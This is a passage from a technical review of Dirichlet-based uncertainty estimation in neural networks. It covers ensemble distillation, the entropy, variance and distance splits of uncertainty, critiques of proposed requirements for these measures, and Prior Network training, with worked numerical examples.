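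The Dirichlet also implies disagreement about the third class, where the ensemble has none. Both members give this class a probability of exactly 5%, yet under the Dirichlet that probability has a standard deviation of 0.177, and some draws give the class almost all the probability. Once the mean is fixed, α0 sets the spread of every class, so no single value can match the ensemble here. Matching its spread would require an α0 of 0.38 for the first class and an infinite α0 for the third.

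### The three-level model

A Dirichlet network could itself have a distribution over its weights. Malinin and Gales describe this combination with a model that has three levels. With θ for the weights and D for the training data, the predicted probability of a class is

P(class | x, D) = ∫∫ P(class | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

The first factor represents data uncertainty, their term for aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the Dirichlet that a network with weights θ outputs, represents distributional uncertainty, which arises when an input does not resemble the training data. The third represents model uncertainty, or uncertainty about the weights.

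Integrating over π first leaves only the mean of each network's Dirichlet, which gives the ordinary Bayesian model. Integrating over θ first merges the Dirichlets into one second-order distribution that includes both distributional and model uncertainty. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the total into three parts:

- Aleatoric: the entropy of π, averaged over every network's Dirichlet.
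- Distributional: the epistemic part of each network's Dirichlet, averaged over the networks.
- Model: the mutual information between the label and the weights, which the ensemble estimator computes from the networks' mean predictions.

For example, suppose two Dirichlet networks output Dir(18, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 18, 1). Their means are the two predictions used above, so the total is again 0.857 nats and the model part is 0.463. Of the remaining 0.394 nats, 0.352 are aleatoric and 0.042 are distributional.

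Because the integral over the weights is intractable, Malinin and Gales replace p(θ | D) with a single trained setting of the weights, which they assume is sufficient given enough training data and suitable regularisation. The model part is then zero by construction. In the example, keeping only the first network gives a total of 0.394 nats, of which 0.042 are epistemic. The other 0.463 nats disappear, and the network's output does not show that a second training run would have favoured a different class.

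Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that this simplification leaves distributional uncertainty without a proper definition. Epistemic uncertainty should depend on what the training data leave undecided, and in the three-level model this dependence comes from the distribution over weights. Without that distribution, the data do not determine how wide the Dirichlet should be, so the training objective has to supply an artificial target.

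Malinin and Gales favor the Dirichlet partly for practical reasons. A Bayesian method works as intended only if the sampled networks agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Choosing a prior and an approximation that guarantee this is hard for networks with tens of millions of weights. A Dirichlet network can instead learn directly to output a wide distribution for unfamiliar inputs.

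### Distilling an ensemble into a Dirichlet network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of others. Usually, the student learns only an ensemble's mean prediction, so information about how much the members disagree is lost. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) used a Dirichlet network as the student so that it could also learn the spread of the members' predictions. This lets a single network represent model uncertainty, because its Dirichlet is fitted to the members' individual predictions.

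Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ensemble. They used 100 networks with different random starting weights.
2. Run every training input through all the members and store the resulting probability vectors.
3. Train the Dirichlet network to maximise the average of ln Dir(π; α) over the stored vectors.

The third step was difficult to optimise at first. On training inputs, the members' predictions cluster in one corner of the triangle, while an untrained Dirichlet network puts most of its density near the centre, so the two distributions barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues therefore divided the scores behind both sets of outputs by a temperature above 1, which moves both distributions towards the centre, and gradually lowered the temperature to 1 during training. They found this essential in their experiments with images.

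The students were more accurate than single networks, though less accurate than the full ensemble. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified:

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of 100 | Student of the mean | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |

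The ensemble's disagreement was harder to reproduce far from the training data. In a test with points arranged in three spiral arms, the student's epistemic uncertainty was low in some patches without training data, where the ensemble's was high. Ensemble members also tend to disagree less on inputs they trained on, so the stored vectors understate their disagreement on new ones. Malinin and colleagues corrected the patches by adding a ring of distant points to the student's training set, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. Such extra inputs don't need labels.

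The choice of a Dirichlet limits how closely the student can match the ensemble. For a single input, the third step is a maximum-likelihood fit, and the best α satisfies

ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0) = average of ln π_k over the members

The fit therefore matches the average log probability of each class, not the mean prediction. For the two members in the example, the solution is about Dir(0.65, 0.65, 0.37), which gives the third class a mean probability of 22%, although both members assign it 5%.

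| Second-order distribution | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Dirichlet with the same mean and total variance | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.298 | 0.559 |
| Dirichlet fitted by maximum likelihood | (0.39, 0.39, 0.22) | 1.068 | 0.673 | 0.395 |

The two fits err in opposite directions on both parts of the split. This example is extreme because the two members disagree almost completely. A Dirichlet describes members that nearly agree much better. Malinin and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 student reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty well on familiar images, but its uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that the members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, and that a mixture of Dirichlets might fit better.

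#### Scaling to many classes

In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) could not get the original objective to start converging on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They traced the problem to improbable classes. Suppose an untrained student outputs the flat Dirichlet, and the ensemble gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the other 999. The gradient, which determines how strongly training adjusts each score, then has a size of about 7.5 for the leading class and 8.6 for each of the others. The combined size for the 999 improbable classes is more than a thousand times that for the leading class. Under the standard classification objective, the gradient has a size of about 1.0 for the leading class and 0.001 for each of the others.

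Their solution first summarises the members' predictions as a single target Dirichlet. Its mean starts as the ensemble's mean, and its precision is estimated as

(K − 1)/(2 × reverse mutual information)

with the reverse mutual information computed from the members' predictions. They then add 1 to every parameter to stabilise training. The student minimises the KL divergence from its own Dirichlet to the target. The direction matters, because the opposite one has the same problem with improbable classes. With this objective, distillation worked on ImageNet and on a translation task with 40,000 classes.

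Adding one to each concentration parameter distorts the target when the ensemble members disagree strongly. For the two members in the example, the estimated precision is only 1.31, and adding the ones gives Dir(1.62, 1.62, 1.07), in which the third class has a mean probability of 25%. The distortion is small only if the estimated precision is much larger than the number of classes.

#### Other teachers

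The same likelihood objective works with any method that generates varied networks. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied it to about 100,000 networks sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior. Storing that many networks was infeasible, so the student trained on each one as the sampler produced it.

Shen and colleagues proposed bootstrap distillation, in which each teacher network trains on a different random sample of the training data. Disagreement among the teachers then also reflects which examples are in the training set, a source of uncertainty that an ordinary deep ensemble omits. A standard bootstrap draws N examples with replacement from a training set of N, so each sample leaves out about 37% of them. Shen and colleagues describe drawing N examples without replacement, but this would return the full training set every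 time, so they must have drawn their samples some other way.

With distillation, prediction takes only as much compute as running one network, but the teachers still have to be trained. The student also inherits the teachers' faults, because it cannot learn about disagreement that is absent from their predictions.

### Fitting a Dirichlet to dropout samples

A Dirichlet can also summarise the outputs of Monte Carlo dropout at prediction time, without a student network. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, run 100 dropout passes and record the probability of the predicted class in each. They rearrange the formula for the variance of a Dirichlet to obtain the precision from the mean and variance of these values:

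α0 = mean × (1 − mean)/variance − 1

The method's uncertainty score is the vacuity, K/α0. It uses only the predicted class, so it ignores how the passes distribute the remaining probability. The score often exceeds 1. For a network trained to classify handwritten digits (K = 10), the median score was 0.33 on new digits (a precision α0 of about 30) and 19.19 on images of clothing (a precision of about 0.5).

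The estimated precision can be negative, which no Dirichlet allows, so Hoblos and colleagues take its absolute value. Negative estimates arise because the usual correction for small samples divides the squared deviations by the number of passes minus one. With L passes, α0 can fall as low as −1/L, which is only −0.01 for 100 passes but −0.5 for two. If the two ensemble members above were dropout passes, the formula would give −0.31 for the first class. A negative estimate indicates extreme disagreement between passes, but taking the absolute value makes it look like an ordinary positive precision.

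*Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Woo, 2022) derives a closed formula for the epistemic part of a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty, assuming that the network's outputs for an input follow a Dirichlet distribution. The formula is long but simplifies to the one Malinin and Gales had published for Dirichlet networks. Applying it to dropout requires first fitting α to the samples, and the result is exact only for the fitted Dirichlet. In the two-member example, the formula gives 0.559 or 0.395 nats depending on how α is fitted, whereas the ensemble estimator gives 0.463 nats directly from the predictions.

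Woo's fitting procedure, as printed, also mistakenly uses the logarithm of the average probability instead of the average of the logarithms, which maximum likelihood requires. The two are equal only if the samples do not vary, so the printed equations have no finite solution. In Woo's experiments, using the analytic formula to choose which images to label improved accuracy on handwritten digits and letters, averaged over three runs.

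### Limits of ensemble disagreement

An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement between its networks, but networks can agree without having learned the right answer. If both members in the example had predicted (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the epistemic part would be zero even if the prediction were badly wrong. The aleatoric part would still be 0.394, so the split would not reveal the error.

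Ensembles are also not guaranteed to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble doesn't explicitly compare a new input with the training data. Its members may not disagree far from that data, so users have to test whether they do. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) raises the related concern that members disagree because of their random starting weights, which don't necessarily reflect what the data leave unknown.

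Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch first showed this for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. As each member averages more networks, the members' predictions move closer together, so their disagreement approaches zero even if the individual networks still differ. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size, and the mutual information between label and group fell as expected, including on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training images.

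A wide network may behave like such a group, because it combines the outputs of many internal units. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, Kirsch found that widening the networks reduced mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then selected ten different subsets of the weights in a single wide network and treated them as an ensemble, which recovered most of the lost mutual information. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Mutual information remained useful for separating digits from clothing, and its AUROC on this task rose slightly with width. Epistemic uncertainty values from narrow and wide networks are therefore hard to compare, even where they still rank inputs usefully.

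Ensemble members can also agree too much for reasons other than width. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process data about connected objects, such as road sensors. Separately trained members learned very similar functions and still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors increased. Under such shifts, an ensemble improved the prediction loss by less than 3% over a single network.

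The evidence from language models is more favourable to ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement between ensemble members by how much the loss in predicting the next token (a word or part of one) falls when the members' predictions are combined. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced this disagreement by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The rest of the avoidable loss, which includes errors shared by all members, fell faster, by about 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore made up a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

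Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested ways to build an ensemble with less computation. If the members share the first half of their training and then continue separately, the fitted formula predicts that they lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent networks would have. Another common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a shared network fixed and trains only a few additional weights for each member. It reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with retraining all the weights from the same starting point. Penalizing members for agreeing increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual members worse.

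## Tests of the measures against stated requirements

Epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare a formula with, so some researchers list properties that a measure should have, then search for second-order distributions on which a formula violates them. One counterexample proves that a formula lacks a property, but researchers disagree about whether several of the listed properties are desirable.

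Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed six requirements:

- Non-negativity: total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- Certainty: epistemic uncertainty is zero if the second-order distribution puts all its probability on one π.
- Flat maximum: total and epistemic uncertainty are highest for the flat distribution.
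- Spread: spreading the distribution more widely around the same mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. In a strict version, both must rise.
- Centre shift: moving the whole distribution towards equal class probabilities, without changing its shape, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. This also has a strict version.
- Location shift: moving the whole distribution in any direction, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

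The entropy split satisfies non-negativity and certainty. It violates each of the other four at least in part.

### Ignorance or conflict

The flat distribution Dir(1, 1), which describes the untested coin, has 0.193 nats of epistemic uncertainty out of a total of 0.693, far below the maximum for a coin. The maximum is 0.693 nats, reached when the coin has either two heads or two tails with equal probability, because all of the uncertainty is then epistemic. Dir(0.01, 0.01) comes close to this case, with 0.677 nats.

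Wimmer and colleagues find this implausible. Someone who knows that both sides of a coin match knows something about the coin, whereas the flat distribution usually represents knowing nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. They also object that the two coins have the same total uncertainty. The total depends only on the mean prediction, so it can't rise when the distribution spreads around that mean. It therefore fails the strict version of the spread requirement.

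No measure can satisfy both the flat maximum and the strict spread requirement. Suppose an untested coin has an unknown chance of heads, π_1. Replacing it with a two-headed coin with probability π_1, and with a two-tailed coin otherwise, keeps the average chance of heads at π_1, so the replacement only spreads the distribution around the same mean. The result is the coin with matching sides. The strict spread requirement says it must have more epistemic uncertainty than the untested coin, which the flat maximum rules out. The same construction works for any number of classes. Under the weak version of the spread requirement, a measure can meet both requirements only by giving the two coins equal epistemic uncertainty.

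Some of the same researchers later replaced the requirement that epistemic uncertainty be highest for a flat distribution over π. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023), a paper on distance-based measures, argues that if every plausible π gives one class a probability of 1, epistemic uncertainty should be highest when each class is equally likely to be that class. Mutual information satisfies this version. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in a paper on variance-based measures with the same main title, keep the original requirement but describe it as hard to satisfy and controversial.

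### Shifts and spreads

Wimmer and colleagues compare two coins to show that mutual information violates the location-shift requirement. The first coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85. They report epistemic uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits (0.027 and 0.030 nats), so mutual information does violate the requirement, but by much less than they reported.

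No Dirichlet is an exact shifted copy of another, because every Dirichlet covers the whole range of probability vectors. But two Dirichlets with different means can have the same standard deviation. For example, the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.1 under both Dir(12, 12) and Dir(12, 3), but the mutual information is 0.020 nats for the first and 0.031 nats for the second.

Whether this is a fault depends on how one scores errors. Predicting a 0.60 chance of heads when the true chance is 0.50 raises the expected logarithmic loss by 0.020 nats, while predicting 0.11 when the true chance is 0.01 raises it by 0.081 nats. The squared error is the same in both cases. The location-shift requirement therefore suits squared error better than logarithmic loss, because the same uncertainty about a probability raises the expected logarithmic loss more when the probability is near 0 or 1.

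The aleatoric part of the entropy split can also violate the centre-shift requirement. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.02 with probability 30% and 0.75 with probability 70%, which gives a mean of 0.531. Lowering both values by 0.01 moves the mean closer to 0.5, but the aleatoric part falls from 0.423 to 0.418 nats. Entropy changes steeply near zero, so the entropy lost at 0.02 outweighs the entropy gained at 0.75.

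Mutual information satisfies even the strict version of the spread requirement, although Wimmer and colleagues state that it can fail the requirement. Spreading the distribution around a fixed mean leaves total uncertainty unchanged and lowers the expected entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, must grow. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves from a chance of heads of either 0.45 or 0.95, with equal probability, to the flat distribution. This changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so the requirement does not apply, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. In the variance paper, Sale and colleagues also note that one of the claimed violations seems to be incorrect.

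### What the aleatoric part estimates

The aleatoric part is an average over beliefs about π, so it depends on what the learner doesn't know. For the untested coin it is 0.5 nats, but the true entropy of a toss could be anything from 0 to 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The estimate is also the same for someone who knows nothing about a new coin and someone who knows that it came from a factory that makes coins of every bias equally often, because both would use Dir(1, 1).

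They use a similar argument against treating total uncertainty as the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts. Before any data arrive, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two maximums are equal, nothing remains for the aleatoric part, even if the outcome is truly random. Total minus epistemic uncertainty could then be at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

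Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, defend adding the aleatoric and epistemic parts by defining them as losses. The total is the expected loss of the best forecast under the learner's current beliefs. The aleatoric part is the expected loss if the learner were first told π, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two, so the parts sum to the total by definition. This justifies the addition, but the aleatoric part is still an expectation under the learner's beliefs rather than the true randomness of the outcome.

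### A flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes

With 1,000 classes, the entropy split classifies only 0.42 of the flat Dirichlet distribution's 6.91 nats of uncertainty as epistemic. It treats the other 94% as aleatoric, although many would call this state total ignorance.

The flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes is a much stronger assumption than it appears. Probability vectors drawn from it have a mean entropy of 6.49 nats, with a standard deviation of only 0.017. Someone who uses it as a prior is therefore almost certain, before seeing any data, that the outcome is highly random. This prior poorly describes a photograph that clearly shows one of the 1,000 objects, because the true entropy of its label is close to zero.

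Smaller parameters with the same uniform mean represent very different beliefs:

| Each α_k | α0 | Aleatoric | Standard deviation of the entropy | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 6.891 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.913 | 0.232 | 3.995 | 58% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.485 | 0.017 | 0.422 | 6% |

In the first row, almost every plausible π gives one class nearly all the probability. This fits the photograph better, but it also assumes that the outcome has almost no randomness.

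When there are many classes, Wolpert and Wolf's estimator depends heavily on its prior because a fixed α gives a narrow spread of entropies. The later estimator averages over many values of α, so its prior covers a wide range of entropies.

The choice also matters for the design of a Dirichlet network. With 1,000 classes and no evidence, the network of Sensoy and colleagues outputs the flat Dirichlet, for which 94% of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The exponential output layer of Malinin and Gales can represent either belief.

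### Replacement measures

Many of the proposed replacements come from changing the loss. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) show in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* that logarithmic loss gives the usual entropy split and squared error gives the variance split. Zero-one loss is 1 if the most probable class in the forecast is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its epistemic part measures uncertainty about which class to predict.

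The choice of loss can reverse which of two distributions has the higher epistemic uncertainty. The variance split gives 0.020 for both Dir(12, 12) and Dir(12, 3), while mutual information is higher for Dir(12, 3). Under zero-one loss, the epistemic part is 0.081 for Dir(12, 12) and 0.0006 for Dir(12, 3). Under Dir(12, 3), heads is almost certainly the better guess, so learning the coin's exact bias would hardly ever change the prediction.

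#### Variance

The variance split satisfies both shift requirements. Moving a distribution without changing its shape leaves its variance the same, and moving it towards the centre raises the aleatoric part. Only the epistemic part meets the strict spread requirement, although Sale and colleagues state that the split does. The total variance, like the total entropy, depends only on the mean.

Variance is also naturally defined for each class, although entropy can be applied class by class too. Sale and colleagues give an example from an ensemble that classified cancers in body scans. For one image, epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask experts to label more scans of those two cancers instead of all three. The example covers only one image, so it doesn't show how reliable the values are.

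Variance makes the many-class problem worse, because its epistemic share is only 0.1% for the flat distribution over 1,000 classes.

#### Pairwise divergence

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* recommends the expected pairwise KL divergence over mutual information because only mutual information assumes that the averaged prediction equals the true model's prediction.

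Hofman and colleagues reach the same measure by assuming that the learner draws its forecast at random from the second-order distribution instead of using the mean. They consider this more faithful to the learner's beliefs. With logarithmic loss, the epistemic part becomes the expected pairwise KL divergence, and with squared error it becomes twice the variance. But most deployed classifiers output the mean, so they don't incur the loss that the random draw adds.

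Unlike the entropy of the mean, the total in the pairwise version is sensitive to spread. The main drawback of the pairwise version, as Sale and colleagues note in the distance paper, is that both the total and the epistemic part can be infinite.

#### Distance

The distance-based measures use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Sale and colleagues define each kind of uncertainty as the distance to the nearest distribution that lacks it. For epistemic uncertainty, the nearest such distribution puts all its probability on one π. The definitions simplify to

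- total = 1 − the largest m_k
- aleatoric = 1 − E[the largest π_k]
- epistemic = half the smallest possible value of E[Σ |π_k − q_k|], over all probability vectors q

For a Dirichlet, the total uncertainty can be computed directly from α. The aleatoric part generally requires simulation, and the epistemic part generally requires a numerical search. For the flat Dirichlet, however, the aleatoric part is 1 − h(K)/K and the epistemic part is (1 − 1/K)^K, where h(K) is the Kth harmonic number.

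All three measures stay between 0 and (K − 1)/K, but the epistemic and aleatoric parts do not generally add up to the total. The distance-based epistemic part can also stay the same when the spread changes. Suppose that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and that each value is then replaced by two equally likely values, one 0.1 lower and one 0.1 higher. The variance rises, but the epistemic part stays at 0.3. The aleatoric part can violate the centre-shift requirement. If the chance of heads is 0.45 with probability 60% and 0.90 with probability 40%, lowering both values by 0.01 reduces the aleatoric part from 0.310 to 0.308.

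| Property | Entropy split | Pairwise KL | Variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part is highest for the flat distribution | No | No | No | No |
| More spread always raises the epistemic part | Yes | Yes, if finite | Yes | No |
| More spread always raises the total | No | Yes, if finite | No | No |
| Centre shift never lowers the aleatoric part | No | No | Yes | No |
| Location shift leaves the epistemic part unchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes |
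| The parts add up to the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For the flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy split | 6.908 | 6.485 | 0.422 | 6% |
| Pairwise KL | 7.484 | 6.485 | 0.999 | 13% |
| Variance | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Distance | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.368 | 37% |

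For the flat Dirichlet, none of the four measures assigns most of the total uncertainty to lack of knowledge. The problem therefore comes largely from using the flat Dirichlet to represent ignorance, and changing the measure does not remove it. Hofman and colleagues add that a distribution that is flat over one quantity is usually not flat over a nonlinear function of it. They also propose measures for credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability vectors with no probabilities assigned to them. A credal set can represent complete ignorance by including every probability vector π.

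### Mutual information as expected information gain

Mutual information is useful for choosing which examples to label, even if it does not measure ignorance. It equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about π, or about a model's parameters, from observing one label. Researchers who use it this way often call it the BALD score. Total uncertainty is a worse guide because it is equally high for the tested and the untested coin.

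*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this short-term gain from the amount by which predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. Mutual information only estimates the second quantity, though it is often read as the quantity itself. For an untested coin, predictive uncertainty starts at 0.693 nats. Unlimited tosses would not reduce it if the coin is fair, and would reduce it to zero if the coin has two heads. The mutual information is 0.193 nats in both cases because it is the average reduction over all biases, so it can be far from the reduction for a particular coin.

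The short-term reading is exact in this example, because the differential entropy falls by 0.193 nats whichever way the first toss lands. In simulations with simple models that allow exact Bayesian updates, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was closer to the true one-step gain than to the long-run reduction. They compared the estimates after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, averaging over 50 runs, but do not claim that the result holds in general.

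In the labelling experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, choosing examples by their BALD score led to better predictions than choosing them by total uncertainty, even though total uncertainty tended to be the better estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty. This may be because someone choosing the next example to label needs to know how much that one example would reduce uncertainty.

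For a Dirichlet network, this defence also assumes that observing class k adds one to α_k, as it would under Bayes' rule. The formula gives the expected gain from that update. In practice, developers retrain the network on the new label, which may change its α for that input by a different amount.

### Disputes over the split itself

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms are too few for the quantities that researchers want to measure. In their account, "aleatoric uncertainty" has referred to at least four things:

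- the randomness of the process that generated the training data
- the randomness of the data used for evaluation
- the predictive uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data
- the expected entropy under the model's current beliefs

These can all differ. For example, a model that lacks a relevant measurement may stay uncertain however much data it is trained on, even if the outcome is not random.

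One proposal starts from a decision and its loss. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs, and the reducible part as the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. Calculating the reducible part requires a loss function, a learning method and a rule for collecting data. The rule matters because, for example, uncertainty about night-time photographs may be reducible only if the new data includes such photographs.

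This definition applies to any learning method, including ones that do not follow Bayes' rule, but it is much harder to compute than a formula in α. It requires simulating future data, normally with the same imperfect model, and retraining the model on them. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty, instead of separating all reducible uncertainty from the rest.

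Definitions of epistemic uncertainty vary just as much. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, review work that equates it with the number of plausible models, with disagreement among models, or with a low density of training data near an input. They argue for separating out a third source, domain uncertainty, which concerns whether an input belongs to the kind of data that the model was trained on. With D for the training data, they combine it with the prediction in a joint distribution:

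p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

The second factor is the ordinary predicted probability of label y for input x. It can be the same for a familiar but ambiguous photograph and a completely unfamiliar one, and the first factor is meant to distinguish the two.

To illustrate the potential benefit of adding the input density, Aldomà and colleagues ranked a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images by how reliable a classifier's predictions should be. Adding the density improved the ranking, but they used the true density, which no deployed system would have. They acknowledge that image density is difficult to estimate and that generative models sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

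They also concede that the joint distribution does not separate the sources of uncertainty. If an input has a relative density of 0.1 and its label has a predicted probability of 0.9, the product is 0.09. Swapping the two values gives the same product, although the first case is an unusual input with an obvious label and the second is a common input with an unlikely label.

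## How a network is trained to output Dirichlet parameters

An ordinary classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If we set α_k = exp(z_k), the Dirichlet mean α_k/α0 equals the softmax output, so any trained classifier can be turned into a Dirichlet network without changing its predictions.

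However, the α0 of such a network means very little, because the standard training objective, cross-entropy (−ln m_y, where y is the correct class), depends only on the mean. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every α_k by the same factor and leaves the loss unchanged. Malinin and Gales therefore call the precision "degenerate" under standard training. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 3) both give the first class a probability of 79%, but they produce Dir(7.4, 1, 1) and Dir(148, 20, 20), whose epistemic uncertainties are 0.090 and 0.005 nats.

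The gradient doesn't directly constrain α0 either. For logit k, the gradient is m_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. These gradients sum to zero, so they never directly raise or lower all the logits together. The logits' common level depends on the starting weights, regularisation and side effects of learning the mean. Each method below adds something to set α0, and this addition largely determines what the epistemic uncertainty means.

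### Prior Networks

Prior Networks keep the exponential output layer and give the network a complete Dirichlet distribution to imitate. For a training image, the target has a sharp peak in the corner of the correct class. For an image from a separate OOD training set, the target is the flat Dirichlet. In their first version, Malinin and Gales minimise the KL divergence from the target to the network's output, which has an exact formula for two Dirichlets:

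KL[Dir(β) ‖ Dir(α)] = ln B(α) − ln B(β) + Σ (β_k − α_k)[ψ(β_k) − ψ(β0)]

Here β contains the target's parameters, β0 is their sum, and B is the normalising constant from the derivation of the expected entropy.

The developer chooses the precision of the sharp target. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for the handwritten-digit and house-number datasets, and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They shifted a little of the target's mean probability to the wrong classes, because putting it all on one class made optimisation difficult. For house numbers and CIFAR-10, they added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss.

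The designer also chooses the OOD training set. For the digit network, the OOD images were synthetic and came from a simple generative model adjusted to produce images near the edge of the digit data. The house-number network used CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects.

#### Reversing the divergence

The first loss fails when similar inputs have different labels. Suppose that half of a group of near-identical images have label A and half have label B, and that the targets are Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101). The single Dirichlet that fits both targets best is about Dir(0.21, 0.21), which matches the average of their expected log probabilities, as in the maximum-likelihood fit used for distillation. Its precision is 0.42. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.457 nats, more than twice the 0.193 of the flat target for OOD inputs, so a familiar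 but ambiguous image would appear more unfamiliar than an OOD one.

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, identified this fault and corrected it by swapping the two distributions in the divergence. The new loss measures the divergence from the network's output to the target. Its average over conflicting labels is lowest at a Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the targets' parameters. In the example this is Dir(51, 51), which has a precision of 102, an epistemic uncertainty of 0.005 nats and the intended sharp peak in the centre.

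On an artificial problem with three overlapping classes, the original loss produced higher mutual information along the boundaries between the classes than outside the training data. The reversed loss produced low mutual information throughout the training data and high mutual information outside it. On CIFAR-10, with no cross-entropy term added to either loss, reversing the loss also reduced the error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network.

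The reversed loss trains the network toward a fixed α0, so α0 does not measure how much data the network was trained on. Each target has a parameter of β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, with β set by hand, so every target has a precision of β + K. Averaging the targets changes the mean but not the precision. A network that fits its targets perfectly would output the same α0 for a class with 50 training images as for one with 5,000.

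Developers can also choose targets that teach the network other behaviour. Malinin and Gales also trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, and set the target Dirichlet parameters to 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. These targets favour the right answer while keeping the uncertainty high.

The main objection to Prior Networks is that they need OOD training data. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) argues that no finite set of examples can represent everything outside the training distribution. Nothing in a Prior Network limits α0 in regions that neither training set covers, so α0 may be very large for a new kind of OOD input.

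### Evidence plus one

Sensoy and colleagues use no OOD data. Their output layer applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and treats the result as evidence. Adding 1 to the evidence for each class gives α_k. Because no parameter can fall below 1, the parameters can't all be scaled by an arbitrary factor while keeping the same mean prediction. With three classes, a mean prediction of 99% for one class requires an α0 of at least 200, since the other two parameters add up to at least 2. A confident mean prediction therefore requires high precision, whichever loss is used.

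They considered three losses:

- the cross-entropy of the mean prediction, ln α0 − ln α_y
- the expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet, ψ(α0) − ψ(α_y)
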